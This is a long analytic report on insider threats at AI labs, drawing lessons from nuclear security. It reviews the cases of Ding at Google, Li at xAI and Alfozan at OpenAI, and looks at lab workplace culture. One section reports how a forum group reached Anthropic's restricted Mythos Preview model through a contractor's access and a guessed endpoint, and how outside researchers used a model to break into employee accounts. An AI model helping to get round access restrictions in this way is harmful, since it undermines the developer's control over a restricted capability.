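### The missile officers who cheated

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly test. Investigators had found the answers on officers' phones during a drug investigation. The Air Force soon suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crew members.

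These officers had clearances, were part of the military's reliability programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, and had to follow very strict procedures. Most of them could probably have reached the 90% pass mark without cheating, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and treated anything below 100% as a failure. After visiting the missile bases, the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said the problem was systemic and described a climate of undue stress and fear. Nine commanders at Malmstrom lost their posts.

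The case shows how a large group of carefully vetted people can bypass rules together and keep quiet about it. It shows nothing directly about espionage, since nobody stole a weapon or sold a secret. Admitting a weakness put an officer's career at risk, and reporting a friend would have ended the friend's career. Commanders could then no longer tell from the test who needed more training.

The case also casts doubt on the CERT centre's suggestion that regimented workplaces may thrive when penalties outweigh positive incentives. But the Air Force found no similar cheating at its other two missile bases, where crews faced similar pressure, so the trouble may have come from local leaders or a few ringleaders. Former officers told journalists that cheating had gone on for years. If so, cheating at the other bases may have gone undetected. The Air Force later made the test pass or fail, so that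 nobody gained anything from a perfect score.

Rewards, like fear, can corrupt a security test. Bunn and Sagan describe mock attacks at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee where a private company supplied the guards. Managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that registered laser "shots", so hits on them did not count. The guard force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Similarly, if an AI lab paid managers bonuses for having few security incidents, reports might fall without any drop in incidents.

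### Why organisations ignore warnings

Having more information doesn't help if nobody wants to act on it. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, write that nobody removed him because the procedure was slow and laborious, the Army needed psychiatrists, and some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer to another base, where other officers would be responsible for him.

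His supervisors therefore wrote him good reviews despite his very poor work. When counterterrorism officials looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist, they relied on those reviews and concluded that he was doing research. A modern hub could make the same mistake, because it depends on what managers are willing to write down.

A duty to report colleagues may not help either. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did.

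Faulty equipment can also lead people to ignore warnings. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the guards had stopped taking alarms seriously. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

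Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work and dealing with bullying bosses. They say these measures are neither difficult nor expensive. They also want organisations to scrap pointless rules. One security specialist estimates that at least 30% of the rules in any large organisation are pointless. But Bunn and Sagan don't expect good management to be enough, so they also recommend defences that could withstand several insiders working together. In 1998, for example, a group at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

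### Is there evidence that the programmes work?

There is very little evidence that any of these programmes prevents serious harm. Organisations can count the people a reliability programme removes, but they can't know how many of them would have done anything wrong. Nuclear sites also have fences, armed guards and radiation detectors, so a long period without a theft doesn't show that psychological interviews work.

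In 2009 a board of scientists that advises the US government on biosecurity opposed a national reliability programme for everyone working with listed pathogens. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become a threat, and worried that they would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage a culture of responsibility, although there was little evidence for that approach either.

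Insider threats are hard to predict because so few people are dangerous. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, one of whom will attempt a serious theft. Even a very accurate psychological review, one that flags 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, would flag about 500 innocent people. Each person flagged would have roughly a one in 600 chance of being the thief. Dismissing everyone flagged would create hundreds of grievances, so any such review has to lead to help or a temporary change of duties instead.

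Official assessments mostly check whether a programme exists. The Department of Energy set up its insider threat programme in 2014, alongside its reliability programme. More than eight years later, GAO reported that the department still hadn't put seven required measures in place, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. It had split responsibility between two offices and hadn't worked out what staff and money the programme needed. By May 2026 the department had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations and part of the other two. Even full compliance wouldn't show whether the programme reduced harm.

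The auditors also counted about 250 insider incidents at the department in 2017, most of them unintentional, according to Fox News. The department and its contractors employed more than 130,000 people in 2022, so this is roughly two incidents per 1,000 workers. That rate seems too low to include every misdirected email and unlocked cabinet, so the count probably depends more on what people report than on how often things go wrong.

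Secrecy makes it harder to learn from experience. *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility* describes a trial of the IAEA's draft method, but the rules barred publication of the answers or results. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, say a shortage of data also makes it hard to detect insiders at nuclear sites. They think AI could help by monitoring several systems around the clock, but warn that it could treat people unfairly or invade their privacy.

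### What an AI lab could copy

An AI lab can't simply adopt the government's vetting system. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that only US citizens can get a security clearance, and only if a government agency sponsors them for a job that requires access to classified information. Investigators examine the person's history, and officials then weigh it against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as debts, drug use and foreign influence. The government keeps vetting people after they are cleared. A lab may have a few cleared staff who work on government contracts, but most of its researchers can't apply because they don't handle classified information.

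An AI lab can check references, qualifications and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign service. It also hires many people from abroad. If it rejected them, it would lose some of its best researchers and could break discrimination law, while treating them as suspects would give loyal staff a grievance. One possible compromise is to follow the pathogen rules, under which the government checks foreign and American scientists alike for a limited set of sensitive jobs. This would probably require new legislation for AI labs.

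Yearly psychological reviews would be even harder to introduce. American disability law limits the medical questions that employers can ask, and a researcher who resented the interviews could join a rival within weeks, an option missile officers don't have. It would make sense for a lab considering such reviews to follow the Department of Energy and first look for technical controls that make them unnecessary. For example, it could require two people to approve any copying of model weights, the digital equivalent of keeping a colleague in view. The group developing a standard for level 5 security will also have to decide how much to ask of staff and how much to leave to technical controls.

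Two-person control doesn't work for ideas that researchers carry in their heads. Governments at least mark their secrets as classified and can prosecute people who reveal them. AI labs publish some of their research and keep the rest confidential, and the boundary can move from month to month. A researcher might give away a valuable method in conversation, assuming she can discuss it because her lab published something similar last year. Labs therefore need to tell staff clearly what they can discuss, and keep that advice up to date.

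People also often leave AI labs for competitors, and a lab that treats every resignation as a betrayal will encourage staff to hide their plans. It could instead have a routine for everyone who leaves that includes promptly ending their access, reviewing their recent downloads and reminding them what they must keep confidential. The routine should cover difficult employees whom everyone is relieved to see go. Hasan's supervisors were glad to pass him on, and lab managers who are equally glad to lose someone may not check what that person took.

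Labs could more easily copy the practice of temporary removal on full pay. A lab could give an engineer work away from the systems that hold its model weights while he dealt with a breakdown or a drinking problem. It would have to restore his access once he recovered, or his colleagues would conclude that asking for help ends a career. It could also promise that its counsellors won't share what he tells them with the security team except in an emergency, a stronger protection than some federal agencies offer.

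Labs could also learn from nuclear safety, where operators analyse accidents and share the lessons with other plants worldwide. Bunn and Sagan found nothing similar in nuclear security, so sites risked repeating one another's mistakes. AI labs compete too fiercely to publish their security failures, but a trusted third party could collect reports, remove the names and tell every lab how insiders had taken files.

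## What has gone wrong at AI labs, and did culture play a part?

AI labs rarely publish details of their insider incidents, so outsiders learn of them mainly from court cases and journalists. By early December 2026, four cases had become public in some detail. A jury has heard the evidence in only one, and the other three rest on allegations by employers, prosecutors or anonymous sources.

### Linwei Ding at Google

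Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Nobody has accused him of taking model weights. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) put the total at about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets.

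According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Around June 2022 he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. He told potential backers that he had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern scan his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

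Google took about 19 months to discover his first upload. In December 2023 it noticed that he had uploaded some files from China, and he assured an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. He resigned a few weeks later. When Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, it searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

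In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the zero to six months that the sentencing guidelines suggested.

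Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him. A jury has found that he stole Google's secrets, but nobody has proved that he did it for China, although some news reports still say he did.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, to a personal device shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI, and had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs. By its account, Li had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and he admitted taking files when confronted.

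A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such orders are meant to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so this one didn't settle whether he stole anything. In October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint still described the theft as a claim by xAI. It also mentioned litigation between Apple and OpenAI over recruits who had allegedly brought confidential files with them. Engineers move between AI companies so often that this may be the most common type of alleged theft. It may also be the hardest to judge from outside, because the accuser is losing talent to the company it accuses.

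### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had studied at MIT and spent five years at Meta. On 30 September 2026, its security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The recorder, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon, was folded in toilet paper. OpenAI's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials.

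*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes how prosecutors reconstructed the preparation from logs and cameras. About six weeks before the alleged bugging, Alfozan asked an internal AI tool which rooms held at least six people and where executives usually met external partners. In the last week of September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. The complaint doesn't charge his wife. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days that month, but none covered the room itself. OpenAI then installed one that did, and on 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI had found the recorder five days before that, although some later reports state that the footage shows him planting it.

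The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI couldn't recover any files from the recorder's memory card, so at first it was unclear whether anyone had recorded anything. On 23 November prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, and many included discussion of possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date and had a photograph of a confidential document about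 a partnership on his phone. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises the Financial Times, reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that staff found the recorder during a routine check.

Prosecutors think Alfozan hid the recorder on about 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it, but they date the recordings across the whole month. If both claims are right, he must have made most of the recordings with a different device or an earlier version of this one.

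Prosecutors haven't committed to a motive. In October they suggested that the engineer wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They cited messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI venture in the kingdom, and alleged that he had searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials.

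Alfozan's lawyers deny that he spied for anyone. One of them, William Pernik, said there was no evidence of spying and that the charge concerns recording, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that Pernik called the conference room "an open room" and said the electronics at Alfozan's home were for household projects, including an improved cat litter box. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to use the room, because only executives and their assistants could book it. Both descriptions could be accurate if staff regularly worked there when it wasn't booked. In November another defence lawyer, David Rizk, told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets.

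A judge first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, then agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and a hearing was scheduled for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, so no jury has yet tested these allegations.

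### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg soon reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly reached the model by using this person's access and making an educated guess about its online location.

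Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group's members reportedly wanted to play with a new model and hadn't used it for hacking. This explanation came from someone familiar with the group, who had an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless. But using a model through somebody else's account is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the account.

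This contractor counts as an insider, but two other intrusions in 2026 came from outside. In July three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV. In late October Cathedral Systems, a security startup, said it had hacked into Anthropic and accessed Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a smaller loss that included some business contacts and basic account records.

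Neither intrusion required a disloyal employee. However, an attacker who takes over an employee's account can open whatever that employee can, so wide internal access makes both outside attacks and insider theft worse.

### Did any of the insiders have a grievance?

Nobody has publicly reported that any of the four insiders felt mistreated. It would have been natural for Ding's lawyers to mention bad treatment by Google when they asked for three months of home confinement instead of prison. But a grievance is also a motive, so a defence lawyer may prefer not to raise one. Alfozan's lawyers have even less reason to, since they deny that he meant any harm.

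Low pay doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Prosecutors said Alfozan had a salary of $385,000 and a profit-sharing package worth $2.2 million. xAI said Li had just received millions for his shares. But well-paid staff can still feel cheated, and a trial might reveal performance reviews and messages to colleagues that would show whether Alfozan did.

Ding is closer to the disengaged insiders in the British cases, who felt no commitment to their employer. He drew a salary from Google while he promoted a company that planned to copy its technology, which suggests little commitment, but the theft and the secret business are the only evidence of how he felt about Google. If stealing from an employer is enough to count someone as uncommitted, no case could contradict the theory.

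### Were they exhausted?

These cases can't show whether tired staff make more mistakes, because all four involve deliberate acts. Ding, for example, uploaded files over almost a year.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and attributed this to human error in packaging a release. Better working conditions might prevent this kind of error, but outsiders don't know whether the people involved were tired, rushed or badly trained, or whether the release process would have led anyone to make the same mistake. To learn from such an accident, a lab would need to record how long those people had been working and how much time they had to check the release, and very few companies publish that information.

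### Did colleagues miss warning signs?

The best sign of a missed warning is that an intern at Google scanned Ding's badge for him, knowing he wanted to appear to be in the building when he wasn't. There is no public record of the intern reporting this before Google began to investigate. An intern is poorly placed to refuse a favour to an experienced engineer or to report him afterwards, so a workplace where junior staff could safely ask about an odd request might have exposed Ding sooner.

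It wouldn't have prevented the main theft, though. The uploads Ding was charged over ended in May 2023, and he was promoting Zhisuan later that year. The intern may also have thought Ding was only dodging a rule about office attendance, rather than stealing.

The signs in Alfozan's case were mostly in computer logs and camera footage, which his co-workers wouldn't have seen. Asking an internal tool where executives meet is also unremarkable, since employees presumably ask such things whenever they arrange a meeting. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to Alfozan's questions before it found the recorder, but the company had not replied when she published. Alfozan had said on a podcast that he wanted to return to Saudi Arabia eventually, but many people who work abroad say something similar.

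None of the public accounts credits a co-worker with raising the alarm. Google searched its records after it heard about Ding's pitch to investors, and xAI says it reviewed its logs. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in a routine check, and a news organisation revealed the access to Mythos Preview. Colleagues may have noticed nothing, or noticed something and kept quiet. But much of the detection came from monitoring and physical searches, so these cases give labs no reason to relax those measures and rely more on trust.

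Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the hidden recorder didn't surprise them, and that staff had been warning about weak security for years. The warnings were about the company's controls in general, so they aren't evidence that anyone suspected Alfozan.

### Did staff bypass controls?

All four insiders allegedly evaded a control or used access in a way their employer hadn't permitted. These cases give little support to the idea that respected staff accept controls more readily, because that idea concerns ordinary staff who find a rule pointless or inconvenient. Ding disguised the files to hide a theft, and xAI accuses Li of deleting logs for the same reason. If the accusations are true, a friendlier security team that explained its rules would not have changed either man's behaviour.

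The intern is a better example. Scanning another person's badge breaks a basic security rule, and the intern apparently did it as a favour. Most of the rule-breaking in the study of remote workers had similarly ordinary motives. An intern who understood that badge records help investigators work out who was where might have refused.

The Mythos Preview contractor falls somewhere in between. Stretching one's access to try an exciting new model is closer to mischief than to espionage, and someone who understood and accepted the reasons for restricting that model might have left it alone. But Anthropic had limited influence over this person's attitude, because a contractor's own employer sets the workload, handles complaints and decides on promotions. A lab could therefore treat its own staff very well and still have an aggrieved or careless insider employed by another company.

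The table sets out the result. "None known" means that public accounts don't mention it, which is weaker than evidence that it was absent.

| Case | Grievance | Exhaustion | Unreported warning signs | Bypassed controls | Offers, money and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft, appealing) | None known | Doesn't explain a year of uploads | Possibly: an intern scanned his badge | Yes: disguised files, and the intern broke a badge rule | Strong: startup job, own company, widely available files |
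| Li, xAI (alleged in a civil suit) | None known | None known | None known | Alleged: deleted logs | Strong if true: new job at a competitor, large share sale |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, pleaded not guilty) | None known | None known | Possibly: internal searches, but no sign that colleagues knew | Alleged: hid a recorder in an executive room | Some: Saudi job approach, motive unproven |
| Contractor, Anthropic (press reports) | None known | None known | None known | Reported: used access beyond its purpose | Some: existing access and curiosity |

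### Outside offers and easy access

The last column is the fullest. Ding, Li and Alfozan each had another job or business in view, or someone who wanted to recruit them. Ding's lawyers argued at his trial that much of the material wasn't really secret because it was available to a large number of Google's employees and contractors. The jury disagreed, but if access was that wide, he probably didn't need to break into anything.

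In a similar case, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Money and a foreign contact seem to explain his case without Twitter's management having played a part.

But outside offers, like grievances, are too common to explain on their own who steals. AI companies recruit from each other constantly, and the labs employ many foreign nationals, some of whom must get offers from governments or companies in their home countries. Presumably almost everyone who gets an outside offer turns it down, or accepts it and leaves without taking anything.

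According to the published dates, Ding began uploading files shortly before his talks with Rongshu and several months before the company offered him a job, so the offer can't have prompted the first uploads. He may have been preparing to look for a new job. If so, he was already less attached to Google, and outsiders don't know whether the cause was ambition, boredom, or something a manager could have noticed and put right.

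Thousands of Ding's colleagues also had access to sensitive files and didn't take them, so wide access doesn't explain his motive either. But a lab can reduce access without knowing anyone's motive, and stricter compartmentation would have left Ding with less to take.

### Why the public cases may mislead

Four cases in which nobody has reported a grievance are very weak evidence against the organisational health argument. If half of all insiders at AI labs had a serious grievance, the chance of picking four at random and finding no grievance among them would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a fifth had one, the chance would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so four cases can't distinguish between a fifth and none at all.

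Even this calculation assumes that every grievance becomes public. If only half of them appear in news reports or court filings, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none in these four cases even if all four insiders had one. The cases are also a poor sample, because somebody had to detect each one and then have a reason to publicise it.

Labs have reasons to keep quiet about cases that grew out of bad management. Suppose an engineer whose manager has bullied him for a year deletes the results of an expensive training run. The lab can probably restore them from a backup. If it sues him, his lawyers can question the manager in public and demand the complaints that HR ignored. The lab may prefer to dismiss him, pay for his silence and tell nobody. It has a stronger reason to sue when a former employee has taken files to a competitor, because it needs a court order to stop the competitor from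 using them.

The people who publicise a case also shape how others see it. OpenAI presented Alfozan's arrest as an example of AI helping to catch insiders. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to win the race to superintelligence. Neither had any reason to ask what it was like to work at OpenAI. Prosecutors focus on what a defendant did and intended, so a court file may not mention his relationship with his manager even when it mattered to him.

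There may also be a bias in the other direction, because quiet, contented spies are the most likely to escape detection. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He is guessing, and he profits from such fears, but nobody can show that his number is too high.

The four cases do support some narrower conclusions. Well-paid staff at leading AI companies can become insider threats, since a jury has convicted one of them. Contractors need attention as well as employees. Labs have to protect conversations and documents about infrastructure as well as model weights, because none of the four cases involved a proven theft of weights. And if the allegations against Li and Alfozan prove true, labs should take particular care when someone is moving to a competitor or negotiating a job elsewhere, however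 content that person appears.

To find out how much the workplace contributes, someone would need to see the cases that labs settle privately. An auditor with confidential access could check whether each person dismissed for a security violation over several years had complained, missed a promotion or worked unusually long hours beforehand. The auditor could make the same checks on colleagues in similar jobs who had done nothing wrong. A lab could start with its own personnel records and security logs, provided it kept the results away from the managers whose conduct they might expose.

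## What are AI labs like to work in?

Public accounts of the four insiders contain almost nothing about their working lives. Company filings, recruitment data and essays by people who have quit give a fuller picture of the labs as workplaces. Figures exist for hiring, pay and turnover, but the evidence on hours, exhaustion and morale is almost entirely anecdotal.

### Hiring and turnover

Anthropic employed 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the start of 2025, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. More than four in five of its staff had therefore joined within the previous 21 months. A manager who has known her team for six weeks can't easily tell whether one of them is behaving oddly, and newcomers may be learning security habits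 from people who are nearly as new.

Aviv Nahum questioned in an article carried by Mint whether the labs' ability to manage insider risk was growing as fast as their workforces. He runs a startup that sells insider-risk software, so he profits from that worry, but the growth in headcount makes his question reasonable.

Two firms have measured turnover at AI labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own database of professionals, counted how many people were still at each lab two years after joining. The count covered people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki compared how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired with how many it lost (reported in Fortune, 2026).

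| Lab | Staff still there after two years | Specialists hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind comes second on one measure and last on the other. The measures cover different periods, and the second, the ratio of hires to departures, also depends on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 specialists and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 1,000 and the other 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though staff are equally likely to leave either lab. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in 2023, and its fall since then could reflect slower hiring, more resignations or both.

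Where people go matters more for security. Of the specialists who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, three in five joined one of three direct competitors (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), taking whatever they remembered with them. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. This suggests that Anthropic was an attractive employer, although SignalFire noted that people tend to flock to a fashionable new startup.

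### Pay and poaching

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in three months of 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts this at more than $322,000 per employee. Nearly two-thirds of the spending was stock, and the rest included benefits and payroll taxes, so a typical employee received much less in cash.

Stock can make colleagues' wealth very unequal. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper. Their holders could buy shares for an average of $2.89 each, while Anthropic's IPO filing assumed a listing price of $74, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The filing doesn't show who holds the options, but such a low average suggests that many went to people who joined early. Two engineers doing the same job may therefore differ in wealth by many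 millions of dollars.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against a similar gap in 2025, when Meta was offering some AI specialists packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He refused to match the offers, saying that nobody should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had thrown a dart and hit their name. He said several employees had turned Meta down, though at least two engineers reportedly accepted. Research on fairness would recommend a consistent, openly explained pay rule, but such a rule can't prevent employees from resenting a colleague who got rich by joining 18 months earlier.

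High retention is also ambiguous. People may stay because they like the place, or because they would lose unvested stock, which they receive only if they stay for a set time. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were also using strict non-compete agreements, which temporarily stop people who leave from working for a rival. In Kelman's terms, staying because of the stock or the agreements is compliance.

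Staff will have less financial reason to stay as they become free to sell their stock. Anthropic has since gone public, and under the terms in its filing, eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company published its 2026 results. SignalFire's figures come from well before this, so they are a poor guide to how many people will stay in 2027.

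### Pace and morale

In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The increase doesn't show that engineers worked longer hours, since the models may have kept producing code after the engineers went home. People still have to decide what the models should build and whether the result is safe to use. If the time for checking hasn't grown with the amount of code, more mistakes will get through, even if the engineers are well rested.

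David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, made the most detailed complaint about pace. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In extracts published in Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on trial and error. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with enough planning and backup that inevitable human mistakes don't end in disaster.

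According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models. It also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This last claim has some support, because the company had recently decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra while safety problems remained.

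Robinson's essay fits the idea that hurried people make more mistakes. But he was writing about unsafe models, not stolen secrets, and the published extracts don't include anyone's working hours.

Evidence on morale is weaker still. *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, an August 2026 newsletter by mtslive, claimed that the mood at the leading labs had never been worse. It cites a restructuring at DeepMind, where co-founder Demis Hassabis was getting a new title, and the departures of famous engineers from Google and senior managers from OpenAI. However, several of these people left to start companies, and mtslive admits that happy people leave great companies too.

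Staff also have to consider that a friendly stranger may be a spy. OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a spy keeps bringing a child to a playground to befriend an employee who is there with their own child. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings about outsiders. Such training may convince people that the threat is real, which the International Atomic Energy Agency considers the foundation of a security culture, but it could also make a demanding job lonelier.

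### Fearing your employer's product

Some people at these companies believe their employer's work could kill everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for controlling an AI much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that employees are more worried the more senior they are.

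These people chose to speak, so nobody can tell from their statements how many of their colleagues agree. Both men criticised the industry under their own names while working for Anthropic, which suggests it is a fairly tolerant employer.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length.

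Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he left, two months before he would have received any stock, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Some headlines wrongly implied he had been there for three years. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about the corners people would cut as the pressure grew. His account is therefore better evidence of how some staff feel than of anything the company did wrong.

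Coxon told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" and expected the next year or two to decide humanity's fate, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. People who believe this will find it hard to take two weeks off, even if the leave policy allows it. Coxon also described a kind of fatalism, in which people accept that the race will happen anyway, keep their heads down and try to make their own part of it safe. "It's happening anyway" resembles the shared excuses that Fida and colleagues linked to misconduct in other workplaces. But Coxon's colleagues used it to justify staying in a job they feared, which is very different from justifying the theft of files.

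Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Shortly before, Anthropic had announced steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, asked researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to consider resigning too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources only insiders have. But he thinks safety work at the labs isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

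Bengio also has jobs to fill at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. His letter says that LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you". In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

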